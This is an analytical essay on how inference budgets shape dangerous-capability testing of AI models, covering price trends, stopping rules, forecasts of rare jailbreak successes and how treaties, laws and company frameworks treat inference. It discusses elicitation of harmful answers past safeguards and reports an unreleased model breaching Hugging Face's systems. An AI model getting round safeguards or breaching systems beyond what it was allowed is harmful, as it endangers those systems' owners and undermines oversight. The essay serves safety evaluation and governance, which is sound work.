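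The experiments with long agent runs are the better guide for a dangerous-capability threshold in hacking, because they measure the capability the threshold covers. The plateaus he found are no reason to expect a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to stop improving after a few thousand tokens when it has a command line and a target. They are more relevant to requests for expert advice, which resemble exam questions. His analysis does compare models across levels of training compute, which the experiments do not. Nobody has yet drawn capability curves for long agent runs with models grouped by training compute, and that is the evidence most needed for an agreement based on training caps.

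### What a fixed sum buys

Whether anyone reaches the upper part of a capability curve depends on the cost. METR suggests fixing a score and reporting the least money needed to reach it, which works only for models that can reach that score. Studies of AI prices apply the same idea over time, usually by tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Their estimates of how much prices fall each year range from less than twofold to more than seventyfold.

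Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes the best-known estimate of how fast inference prices fall, which tracks the price per token at equal performance from April 2023 to March 2025. Ruiloba Portilla reports that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and score, with a median of 50-fold. The estimate doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, so a newer model with cheap tokens and long reasoning looks cheaper than it is.

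Ruiloba Portilla's own estimate accounts for the number of tokens used. He multiplied each model's price per output token by the output tokens it used on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. He then tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several score levels and found that this cost fell by a median of 73-fold a year. The weighted average was 32,000-fold because one level started with the very expensive o1. Without that level, it was 27-fold. His calculation leaves out input tokens, which add little to the cost of short questions but a great deal to the cost of running agents.

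In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a much slower fall than Epoch AI did, around 5- to 10-fold a year. They used input and output prices and token counts to estimate the cost of running a whole test between April 2024 and November 2025, then fitted a trend to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME problems. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's estimate to counting tokens, starting later and covering many more models.

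In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that inference prices fall 13-fold a year. The estimate uses the cost per question on five tests, including the tokens used, so it measures nearly the same thing as Gundlach and colleagues did. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the report. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004.

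Part of the remaining spread comes from how new the ability is. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given score falls by about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, these rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and 5-fold, close to the estimates of Ruiloba Portilla and of Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues also found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A new ability that is expensive when a tester finds it could therefore become affordable much sooner than the average rate implies.

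Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead measured the posted price per token across the whole market. He estimated each model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks and used a regression to separate changes in price from changes in ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months when new models entered his data, and he found no fall between January and July 2026. When he followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price per token fell by about 37% a year for one level and 57% for a higher one. Both rates are still far slower than in the other studies, so averaging over everything on sale does not explain the difference. He notes that those studies cover different periods and score levels.

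Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, the figure that matters most to someone buying a result. His intervals for the change in that price all included zero, so it could have risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. He reported a per-task result in the first version of his paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. His data included only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, so he does not claim to have refuted it.

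The table applies each estimate to a task that costs $10,000 today. The last column assumes that the rate stays constant and, for estimates of price per token, that the number of tokens does too.

| What the estimate follows | Source | Fall per year | Time until the task costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest cost of a set of tests at a given score | Ruiloba Portilla | 73-fold (median) | 13 months |
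| Cheapest price per token at a given score | Epoch AI, 2025 | 50-fold (median) | 14 months |
| Cheapest cost per question at a given score | Epoch AI, 2026 | 13-fold | 22 months |
| Cost of one test at a given score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Average price per token at a given ability | Zhu | 1.7-fold | 9 years |
| Price per token of the same model | Zhu | 1.07-fold | 66 years |

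### Cheaper ability and an unchanged model

The last row matters most for a model that passed its test and whose weights have not changed. Prices for a given ability fall because developers release new models that do the same work for less, while the prices of old models barely move. Zhu found a fall of about 7% a year for models already on sale, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for an existing proprietary model in their data. A customer of the tested model can therefore buy roughly the same number of tokens for the same money a year later.

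People who run open-weight models on their own machines benefit as hardware improves. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as many tokens each year. At that pace, it would take more than eight years for the same money to buy twenty times as many tokens, which is the difference between AISI's smaller and larger budgets on hacking tasks. Better software for running models would shorten that time, but a tested model is still more likely to cross a threshold because someone spends more on it than because its tokens become cheaper.

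Falling prices matter more for future models. A cheap new model can offer an ability that only the most expensive models had last year, and it may be small enough to escape rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some of the fall in prices comes from using one to two orders of magnitude more training compute for each order of magnitude of inference compute saved. Developers can do this by training a small model for longer than usual or on the output of a larger one. A strict cap on training compute would slow this process by limiting both methods.

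Better hardware and methods would still lower prices. After removing the effects of hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better methods. They count learning from a larger model's output among these methods, so a cap would probably reduce this part of the fall too.

Although old abilities get cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model of the day on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and think for longer. When they held the cost of running the test constant, about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond disappeared. The effect was much smaller on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a software test. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, likewise found that limiting spending to between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a person would cost barely slowed the growth of time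 horizons. It cautions that models succeed on few long tasks, and that these are probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

Testers of new models therefore pay more and more to find abilities that will soon cost users much less. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* says this makes it harder to prepare for what models will soon be able to do. If the price of a new ability falls 13-fold in a year, a test that costs $1,300 per attempt shows what a $100 attempt may achieve a year later, probably with a different model.

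None of these estimates comes from long hacking runs. The closest is for SWE-bench Verified, where Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32 and so includes a price rise. The estimates also depend on public tests that developers may have trained on. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine tests he could check. Without those six, his central estimate of the price fall dropped from 40% a year to about 29%, though the difference was within the margin of error. Prices for success on private tasks, such as AISI's, might therefore fall more slowly.

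The number of tokens needed for a given result also changes between models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models that reached about 27% on FrontierMath. o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. A fixed token budget for testing therefore allows a newer model to do more work than an older one, and the amount of work a fixed dollar budget allows changes at a different rate.

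## Choosing a test budget and forecasting performance beyond it

Testers cannot run every task at the largest budget a user might afford, because they have to pay for many tasks, each run several times, while the user may need only one. Noam Brown of OpenAI argued in June 2026 that a state could spend more than $10 million on a single task, while an evaluation takes thousands of runs. McFadyen and colleagues ran each of their six main models 3,980 times (398 tasks, ten runs each). At $10 million a run, that would cost about $40 billion per model.

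Smaller increases are affordable. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five runs on each of 71 tasks cost roughly $3,500. A limit of a billion tokens would raise that at most twentyfold, to about $70,000, which a government institute could afford when testing an important model. But where success rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, the returns diminish, because each doubling adds the same few percentage points and costs as much as all the earlier doublings together.

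Testers are also short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time with models than they used to. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations of the most advanced models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. Buying more machines does not shorten a long run, because each step depends on the one before.

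Brown wants evaluations to show curves of performance against compute, because he thinks single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Testers still have to stop at some compute budget, so they need a way to judge whether they stopped too soon.

### The slope at the limit

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising where the test ends:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

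Here y(cap) is the success rate at the token limit, in percentage points, and y(cap/2) is the rate at half the limit. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They say the curve has reached a plateau if g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

This criterion is stricter when a model has fewer runs. On AISI's hacking tasks, each model had 355 runs, so one success adds 0.28 percentage points to its success rate. One success in the second half of the budget, between 25 and 50 million tokens, gives g = 0.94, and two give 1.87. A model therefore counts as having reached a plateau if at most one run succeeded in that half. On FrontierMath, each model had only 60 runs with feedback, and a single late success gives g = 5.5.

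A small test can easily miss a real slope. Suppose that 1% of runs would succeed during the last doubling of the budget, which makes the true g about 3.3. A test with 60 runs would have no late successes 55% of the time and would wrongly indicate a plateau. A test with 355 runs would have at most one late success about 13% of the time, which would lead to the same mistake. McFadyen and colleagues call their cut-off a descriptive convention, and it should be treated only as one.

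Their data offer a second check that needs no extrapolation. Each run with feedback ended when the model succeeded, kept repeating the same answer, or ran out of tokens. Only the runs that ran out of tokens could have benefited from a larger limit, and they made up 13.2% of runs on TerminalBench, 5.0% on FrontierMath and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. With the same scaffold and stopping rule, a larger budget could not have raised the success rate by more than that many percentage points. Testers who report the share of runs that hit the limit therefore give readers an upper bound on the gain from a larger budget, as well as a score.

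### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs) has stopped rising with more compute. It reports reach and reliability at different budgets so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

A success rate can keep rising because a model solves familiar tasks more consistently, but reach rises only when the model solves new ones. Reach is therefore a better measure than the slope for a threshold that depends on whether a model can do something at all.

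However, requiring two successes can miss tasks that a model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a task in 10% of runs, five runs will include two or more successes only about 8% of the time. The tester will usually record the task as out of reach, although someone who can afford many more runs will probably solve it. Testers can fix this with more runs per task, but that multiplies the cost of testing at the largest budgets, which is already the most expensive part of the test.

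AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a single minimum budget for a whole set of tasks would also make little sense. On its simulated corporate network, for example, testing a model with fewer than 30 million tokens does not show whether it can finish the attack.

### Why the cheapest success is not the highest score

Irregular proposed cost per success as a different guide to choosing a budget. With AISI, it plotted this cost against the budget on sets of difficult hacking challenges and found that it first fell and then rose. With a small budget, few runs succeed, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, most of the extra money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it cannot solve.

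AISI suggests that testers look for the lowest point of this curve to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. But the budget at that point can be far below the one at which capability peaks. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A success takes at most 40 million tokens on average at the smaller budget, and at least 117 million at the larger one if every failed run uses its whole budget, so a tester who chose the budget with fewer tokens per success would report 5% instead of 30%.

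For a log-linear curve, the lowest point can be calculated. Suppose success is a × ln(B/B₀), where B is the budget, B₀ is the budget at which the model first starts to succeed, and every run uses its full budget. The cost per success is then proportional to

B / ln(B/B₀)

The compute used per success is lowest when B is about 2.7 times B₀, where the success rate equals a. If each doubling of the budget adds seven points, a is about 10 points, so each success takes the least compute when the model fails 90% of the time. Reaching a 50% success rate takes a budget about fifty times larger. In practice, successful runs stop early, which moves the minimum to a slightly larger budget but doesn't change the conclusion.

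The lowest cost per success shows what an attacker who can retry freely would pay. An attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders needs the highest possible chance of success on each attempt, and would pay for the larger budget. Averaging over mixed tasks misleadingly shifts the lowest-cost point towards small budgets, because easy tasks supply most of the successes. Testers should calculate this point separately for the tasks that matter most.

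### Saving tokens on runs that add little

Testers can use larger budgets if they avoid wasted runs. AISI's tool optstop tracks the uncertainty in each estimate and stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs with no effect on the scores. Those benchmarks, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, consist of short questions, and AISI says the savings would be smaller if fewer runs had been planned. It also warns that early stopping is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, so the tool requires more data when estimated success is below 1%.

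*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens individual runs instead. Two classifiers monitor an agent at each step and stop the run when they predict success or failure with high confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35% of runs early, saved 33% of input tokens, and changed agents' measured success rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

Saving a third of the tokens would let a tester raise the limit by half, which is less than one doubling. The error of 1.1 points is also larger than the 0.3 points per doubling that McFadyen and colleagues use to separate growth from a plateau. The greatest risk is stopping runs that would have succeeded later. The classifiers learn from other agents' runs, so they may treat a mistake as fatal when a newer model would have recovered from it.

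### Extending the curve

Stopping rules cannot close a gap between a $10 run and a $10 million one, so testers also need to forecast performance at budgets they don't test. AISI said in mid-2026 that it was developing methods to estimate performance at large budgets from cheaper runs, and listed whether this is possible as an open question.

The simplest method fits a line to the measured part of the curve and extends it. METR describes two common shapes: log-linear scaling, in which multiplying the budget by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the score, and a power law, in which it multiplies the score by a fixed factor. In AISI's illustration, a 25-fold increase in tokens raises success from 5% to 30%. After another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, the log-linear forecast is 55% and the power-law forecast is 180%, which is impossible. The log-linear forecast also passes 100%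 eventually.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested how long such lines stay straight by tracking four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many samples beats the best of the smaller set ten times for every loss.

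The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the slope of each curve peaked and then declined, until extending a run scaled no better than taking independent samples. Extrapolating from the steepest part of a curve would therefore overestimate what a longer run achieves. A user who can recognise the best result could switch to many separate runs at that point, so the sampling line is a more useful guide to performance at larger budgets than the agent's own flattening curve.

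### Fitting the distribution of task difficulty

Testers can forecast performance over repeated attempts from the spread of difficulty across tasks, as Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared that approach with line fitting and then improved it. Two of the lead researchers on this study had also worked on the Schaeffer paper.

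Their version fits a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the number of successes on each task, choosing the parameters that make those counts most likely. A task with no successes needs no special treatment, because the method uses the probability of seeing zero successes. The researchers also changed how they allocate samples, giving each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest tasks matter most to the forecast.

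They tested the forecasts on recorded data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, covering programming contests, mathematics and harmful requests that try to get past a model's safeguards. They fitted each method to between one and a hundred attempts per problem and predicted success for up to 1,000 attempts. Line fitting did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. The earlier distribution method consistently predicted too little success for large numbers of attempts, because it gave too many tasks a success rate near zero. The new method's predictions were the most accurate for every model and dataset.

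Line fitting fails partly because the early part of a curve can follow a different pattern from the later part. Easy tasks are solved quickly at first, and a line extends that pace to the hard ones, which makes the forecast too high. A forecast can also be too low. Schaeffer and colleagues describe tests in which Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, complied with every harmful prompt within the sample. With no very hard prompts left, the attacks' failure rate fell faster than any power law, so a power-law forecast would have underestimated their success.

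Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that companies need forecasts for attempt counts several orders of magnitude above 10,000, and that their data cannot measure success rates below one in 10,000. Their method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to agents that learn from earlier failures or repair code after reading error messages, as most current agents do.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

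Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied a different kind of repetition in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Users send many different queries, and some are much better than others at getting a dangerous answer. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour in question. They then forecast the highest such probability among a much larger number of queries.

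The method uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, then −ln p should follow a power law in n. The researchers fitted this law to the ten highest values in the test and extended it to larger n.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a dangerous answer once in a million replies, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. If p is the probability that the worst query gets a dangerous answer in one reply, the tenfold increase in queries has cut −ln p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each of the next two tenfold increases also cuts it by a third, it falls to 4.1, and the worst of 100,000 queries should get a dangerous answer about once in 60 replies. A test with 1,000 queries and one reply each would probably have produced no dangerous answers.

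The forecasting method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. For misuse, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 did so 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In a safety test, a forecast that is too low is the worse error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

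Across all these settings, the average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts also depend on which ten queries happen to score highest in the test. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their data, and they assumed that later users would ask the same kinds of question. That assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's replies.

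Their study also measured willingness more than ability, because the researchers checked for a particular sentence or keyword that the model already knew, such as "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas. The method forecasts how often a safeguard will fail, but nobody has shown that it can forecast whether a model will carry out a long task that it has never completed.

### What defeats a forecast

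The tested methods all extrapolate to more attempts or queries, but the largest gains in hacking came from longer runs. Repeating short runs cannot finish a long task, so forecasts for long runs have to start from fairly long ones.

Tasks that the model never solves in the test make forecasting difficult even for repeated attempts. Five failures in a row, the usual number of runs in AISI's tests, rule out only success rates above about 45%. A beta distribution of success rates also gives zero probability to tasks that the model can never solve, so its forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible for the model, the forecast will look right for a while and then become too high.

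The curve may also bend beyond the tested range. Ruiloba Portilla's curves flattened but most of AISI's did not, so a tester cannot assume either outcome. Fitting more data from below the bend does little to locate it.

A forecast that works for one scaffold can be useless for another. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fifteen hard programming tasks and compared several ways of using the same number of tokens.

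| Tokens per task | Reasoning only | Best of several answers | Single agent with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% |

A tester who only sampled several answers would have seen a flat curve near 80% and forecast a plateau. But the agent that used feedback solved nearly every task with 20,000 tokens. Fifteen tasks are too few for precise figures, but the gap at 5,000 tokens is more than two tasks, and the plateau clearly came from the method, not the model.

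The effect of more time also depends on what the agent knows about the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied both the time allowed and the information given to agents on a set of research tasks. When the task was to estimate redshift, a measurement used in astronomy, agents with no extra information scored worse with more time, perhaps because they went further down a wrong path. With a description of the interface, they scored better with more time. With the full protocol, time made no difference because every run already matched the reference result. A user with expert knowledge may therefore get better results from more time on a task where the tester saw scores fall.

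Some runs will last longer than any evaluation, so testers can observe only the start. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can forecast the rest. The models see the scores from the first 5–20% of an agent's run, sometimes with a description of the task and setup, and predict the best score at later points. When they see only 5%, they predict scores at up to twenty times the observed length.

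Two features of that design limit its use for forecasting dangerous abilities. A run needs at least three scored checks before the forecast. This suits optimisation problems and AISI's simulated network, where a model earns partial credit, but not most hacking tasks. The main measure of forecasting skill also excludes runs that never improve after the cut, though the researchers report these separately. Those runs matter because a safety tester needs to know whether a stalled agent is stuck for good or will succeed a week later.

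## What laws, draft agreements and company frameworks say about inference budgets

Testing at large inference budgets is expensive, so many testers will do only as much as a law or their company's policy requires. A rule can miss abilities that appear at high budgets if it counts only training compute, doesn't require a test of the finished model, lets testers choose any budget without disclosing it, or requires a new test only when the weights change.

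### MIRI's draft agreement

No international agreement in force limits the compute used for training or inference. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

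| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Article II defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers therefore could not avoid the limits by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. But running a finished model does not change its parameters, so inference does not count as training, however much compute it uses.

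This definition also leaves out inference that produces training data. Under the draft, a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to run an existing model that writes high-quality reasoning, then train a new model on the result, and only the training would count. Ruiloba Portilla worried about this use of inference. The draft offers some protection, because developers must show inspectors all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors can refuse approval.

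The limits in Article IV apply to each training run, although the main text describes them as limits on total training FLOP. Read literally, the article would let a developer train the same model many times, using just under 10²² FLOP each time, without reporting any of the runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of that size takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. Ten such runs would use as much compute as the ban on further training allows in a single run. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make use of longer inference runs, so negotiators would need to say how successive training runs add up.

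### Existing models under the draft

The draft lets people keep using models that exist when it takes effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, and the draft's commentary says it is not feasible to stop people using those. The 10²³ limit is instead meant to prevent large modifications.

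For inference budgets, this exemption matters more than the cap on new models. A user could run a model trained far above the cap with as many tokens as they could afford. The models in AISI's simulated attacks already exist, and the results of several were still improving at 100 million tokens. A ban on new training would not change what those models can do with a larger budget.

The draft's commentary says that if someone has already trained a system that could cause catastrophe through inference, governments must control inference as well as training, which "would require more invasive measures". Scher and colleagues judged that the models existing in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. METR's later experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun gives this judgement some support, though it covered one narrow task and did not include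 the newest models. The judgement does not cover criminals using existing models to attack networks.

The draft is meant to slow improvements in how people use inference, and its commentary says the research ban must cover better algorithms for pretraining, post-training and inference. But Article VIII lists training methods, distributed training, and chip design and manufacture, not better scaffolds for existing models. Research on scaffolds might fall under the article's general ban on research that materially advances towards superintelligence, or under its exemption for research on specific applications.

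Under the draft, the coalition's technical body can also inspect models during monitored training runs and pause a run that shows worrying abilities. Article XIII provides for evaluations of models trained between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly so that the technical body can adjust the limits as methods improve. The body's head can change the limits immediately, for thirty days, if delay would pose a security risk. If the evaluations used small inference budgets, the technical body could wrongly conclude that a limit was safe.

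### Reasons for a cap as low as 10²⁴

MIRI staff explained the numbers in a later post. They would have preferred to limit capability, but developers can only measure a model's abilities after training it, which may be too late. They also argued that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws predict how well a larger model will guess the next piece of text, but only for fixed algorithms and data, and they do not show which dangerous abilities the model will have.

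The post justifies a low cap partly by progress in algorithms, which cuts the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, and perhaps faster. The drafters imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, when, at threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained with 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ at the time of writing. They also thought the best models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, so they set the cap below the level of those models.

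The drafters did not set aside a specific part of this margin for inference. After two years of algorithmic progress, and with as much extra inference as Villalobos and Atkinson thought useful, a model at the cap could perform on most language tasks like one trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP, and on reasoning tasks like one trained with about 10²⁷. These estimates are rough, but they show how quickly a low cap could lose its margin. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk more generally. They cite OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs, and say the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

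One reader of MIRI's post pointed out that 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶, so policymakers might reject it as extreme. The reader also thought political feasibility had determined the legal thresholds more than safety analysis had, and MIRI agreed in its reply. Another reader thought superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, no training cap would be practical to enforce, and limits on inference would face the same difficulty.

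### Laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. It does not ban them, but their developers must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act counts cumulative training compute, which its recitals say includes the generation of synthetic data before release. It therefore covers the inference used to produce training data, which MIRI's draft leaves out. Neither counts customers' inference.

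The Act's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further on testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to bring out a model's abilities with the best available techniques, such as adapting the compute used at test time, and to match the effort that a realistic misuser could make. The Code also lists an increase in inference compute among the changes that can require a developer to update its report on a model after release.

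The Code therefore covers inference both in the original test and in the reasons for a new one. But it sets no token or dollar amount and does not require developers to publish a capability curve, so two signatories could test similar models at very different budgets and both claim to comply. The Code's systemic-risk duties also apply only to models that the Act classes as posing such risk. DeepSeek-R1 falls below the Act's main threshold for that class, although the Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds.

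California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, and a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The law lets developers choose the tests and their inference budgets. A customer who runs an unchanged model with a thousand times the budget does not modify it, so the developer need not report again. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure.

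### Company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The policies share some elements, including capability thresholds, but differ in how much they specify about testing.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, Google DeepMind writes that its evaluations "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that they also cover systems people are likely to build with the model. The words "seek to" and "appropriate" let Google DeepMind decide how much inference compute to use, and the passage does not require it to publish the amount.

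The framework also says that other people may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, and it calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google does not expect outsiders to try much harder than its own staff. Google may judge that ability partly by how much its models speed up its own work.

Some of Google DeepMind's thresholds imply a limit on the inference budget because they describe the attacker. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors". A test therefore does not need to match a state's budget, but it should cover what a small group could afford. As prices fall, such a group can buy more inference, even if the threshold's wording stays the same.

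Google also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous levels to warn that a model may reach them before the next assessment. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before its next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels is meant to cover progress between models, but if users can also make the tested model more capable by spending more on inference, they use up some of that gap.

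Google's rule for repeating the full assessment became narrower between late 2025 and April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that a later version of a model gets a further assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The April framework adds a second condition, that Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. Google checks for such increases after each post-training run. Neither document calls for a new assessment solely because a model with unchanged weights gets a larger inference budget, though Google also monitors models after release and may discover new dangers then.

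The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". The definition doesn't specify a number of attempts, tokens or dollars. Read literally, it covers even a model that succeeds only once in a thousand expensive attempts.

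The same version of the framework commits OpenAI to testing with its most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, to approximate what an attacker could achieve. This is stronger than Google's "appropriate", but it sets no total token budget or number of attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, describing what it could do "with the right tools and access". This wording implies that ability depends on the setup but does not mention cost.

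Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes its current practice as a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI also monitors models in most settings where people use them, which could reveal abilities that the reviews missed.

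Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the one on METR's list, called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The second condition could be met without a jump in test scores, and better scaffolds and ways of using long runs could count toward it. Anthropic has since replaced this version.

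### The release of Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google sells a larger inference budget as a product called Deep Think, which it describes as a mode that uses parallel reasoning to explore several hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is a separate safety document for the previous generation of the mode. For the next generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists Deep Think as an optional setting of the base model.

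The earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had shown why the mode might need its own tests. It was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the dangerous level, but later analysis found that it had not. Google then revised the threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert level. Because the threshold had changed, the two results do not show whether the newer model was less dangerous.

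Google first released Deep Think for Gemini 3 to subscribers in December 2025, after announcing in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get access before them. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that a preview of the mode scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. The mode cost 100 times as much, so the gain was about 7 points for each tenfold increase in spending.

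In February 2026, Google released what it called a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The upgraded system scored 84.6% on the same puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google published no model card or safety results with the upgrade. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that this "seems nuts" given the jump in capabilities, and argued that companies that disclose nothing escape the criticism that companies publishing their risks receive.

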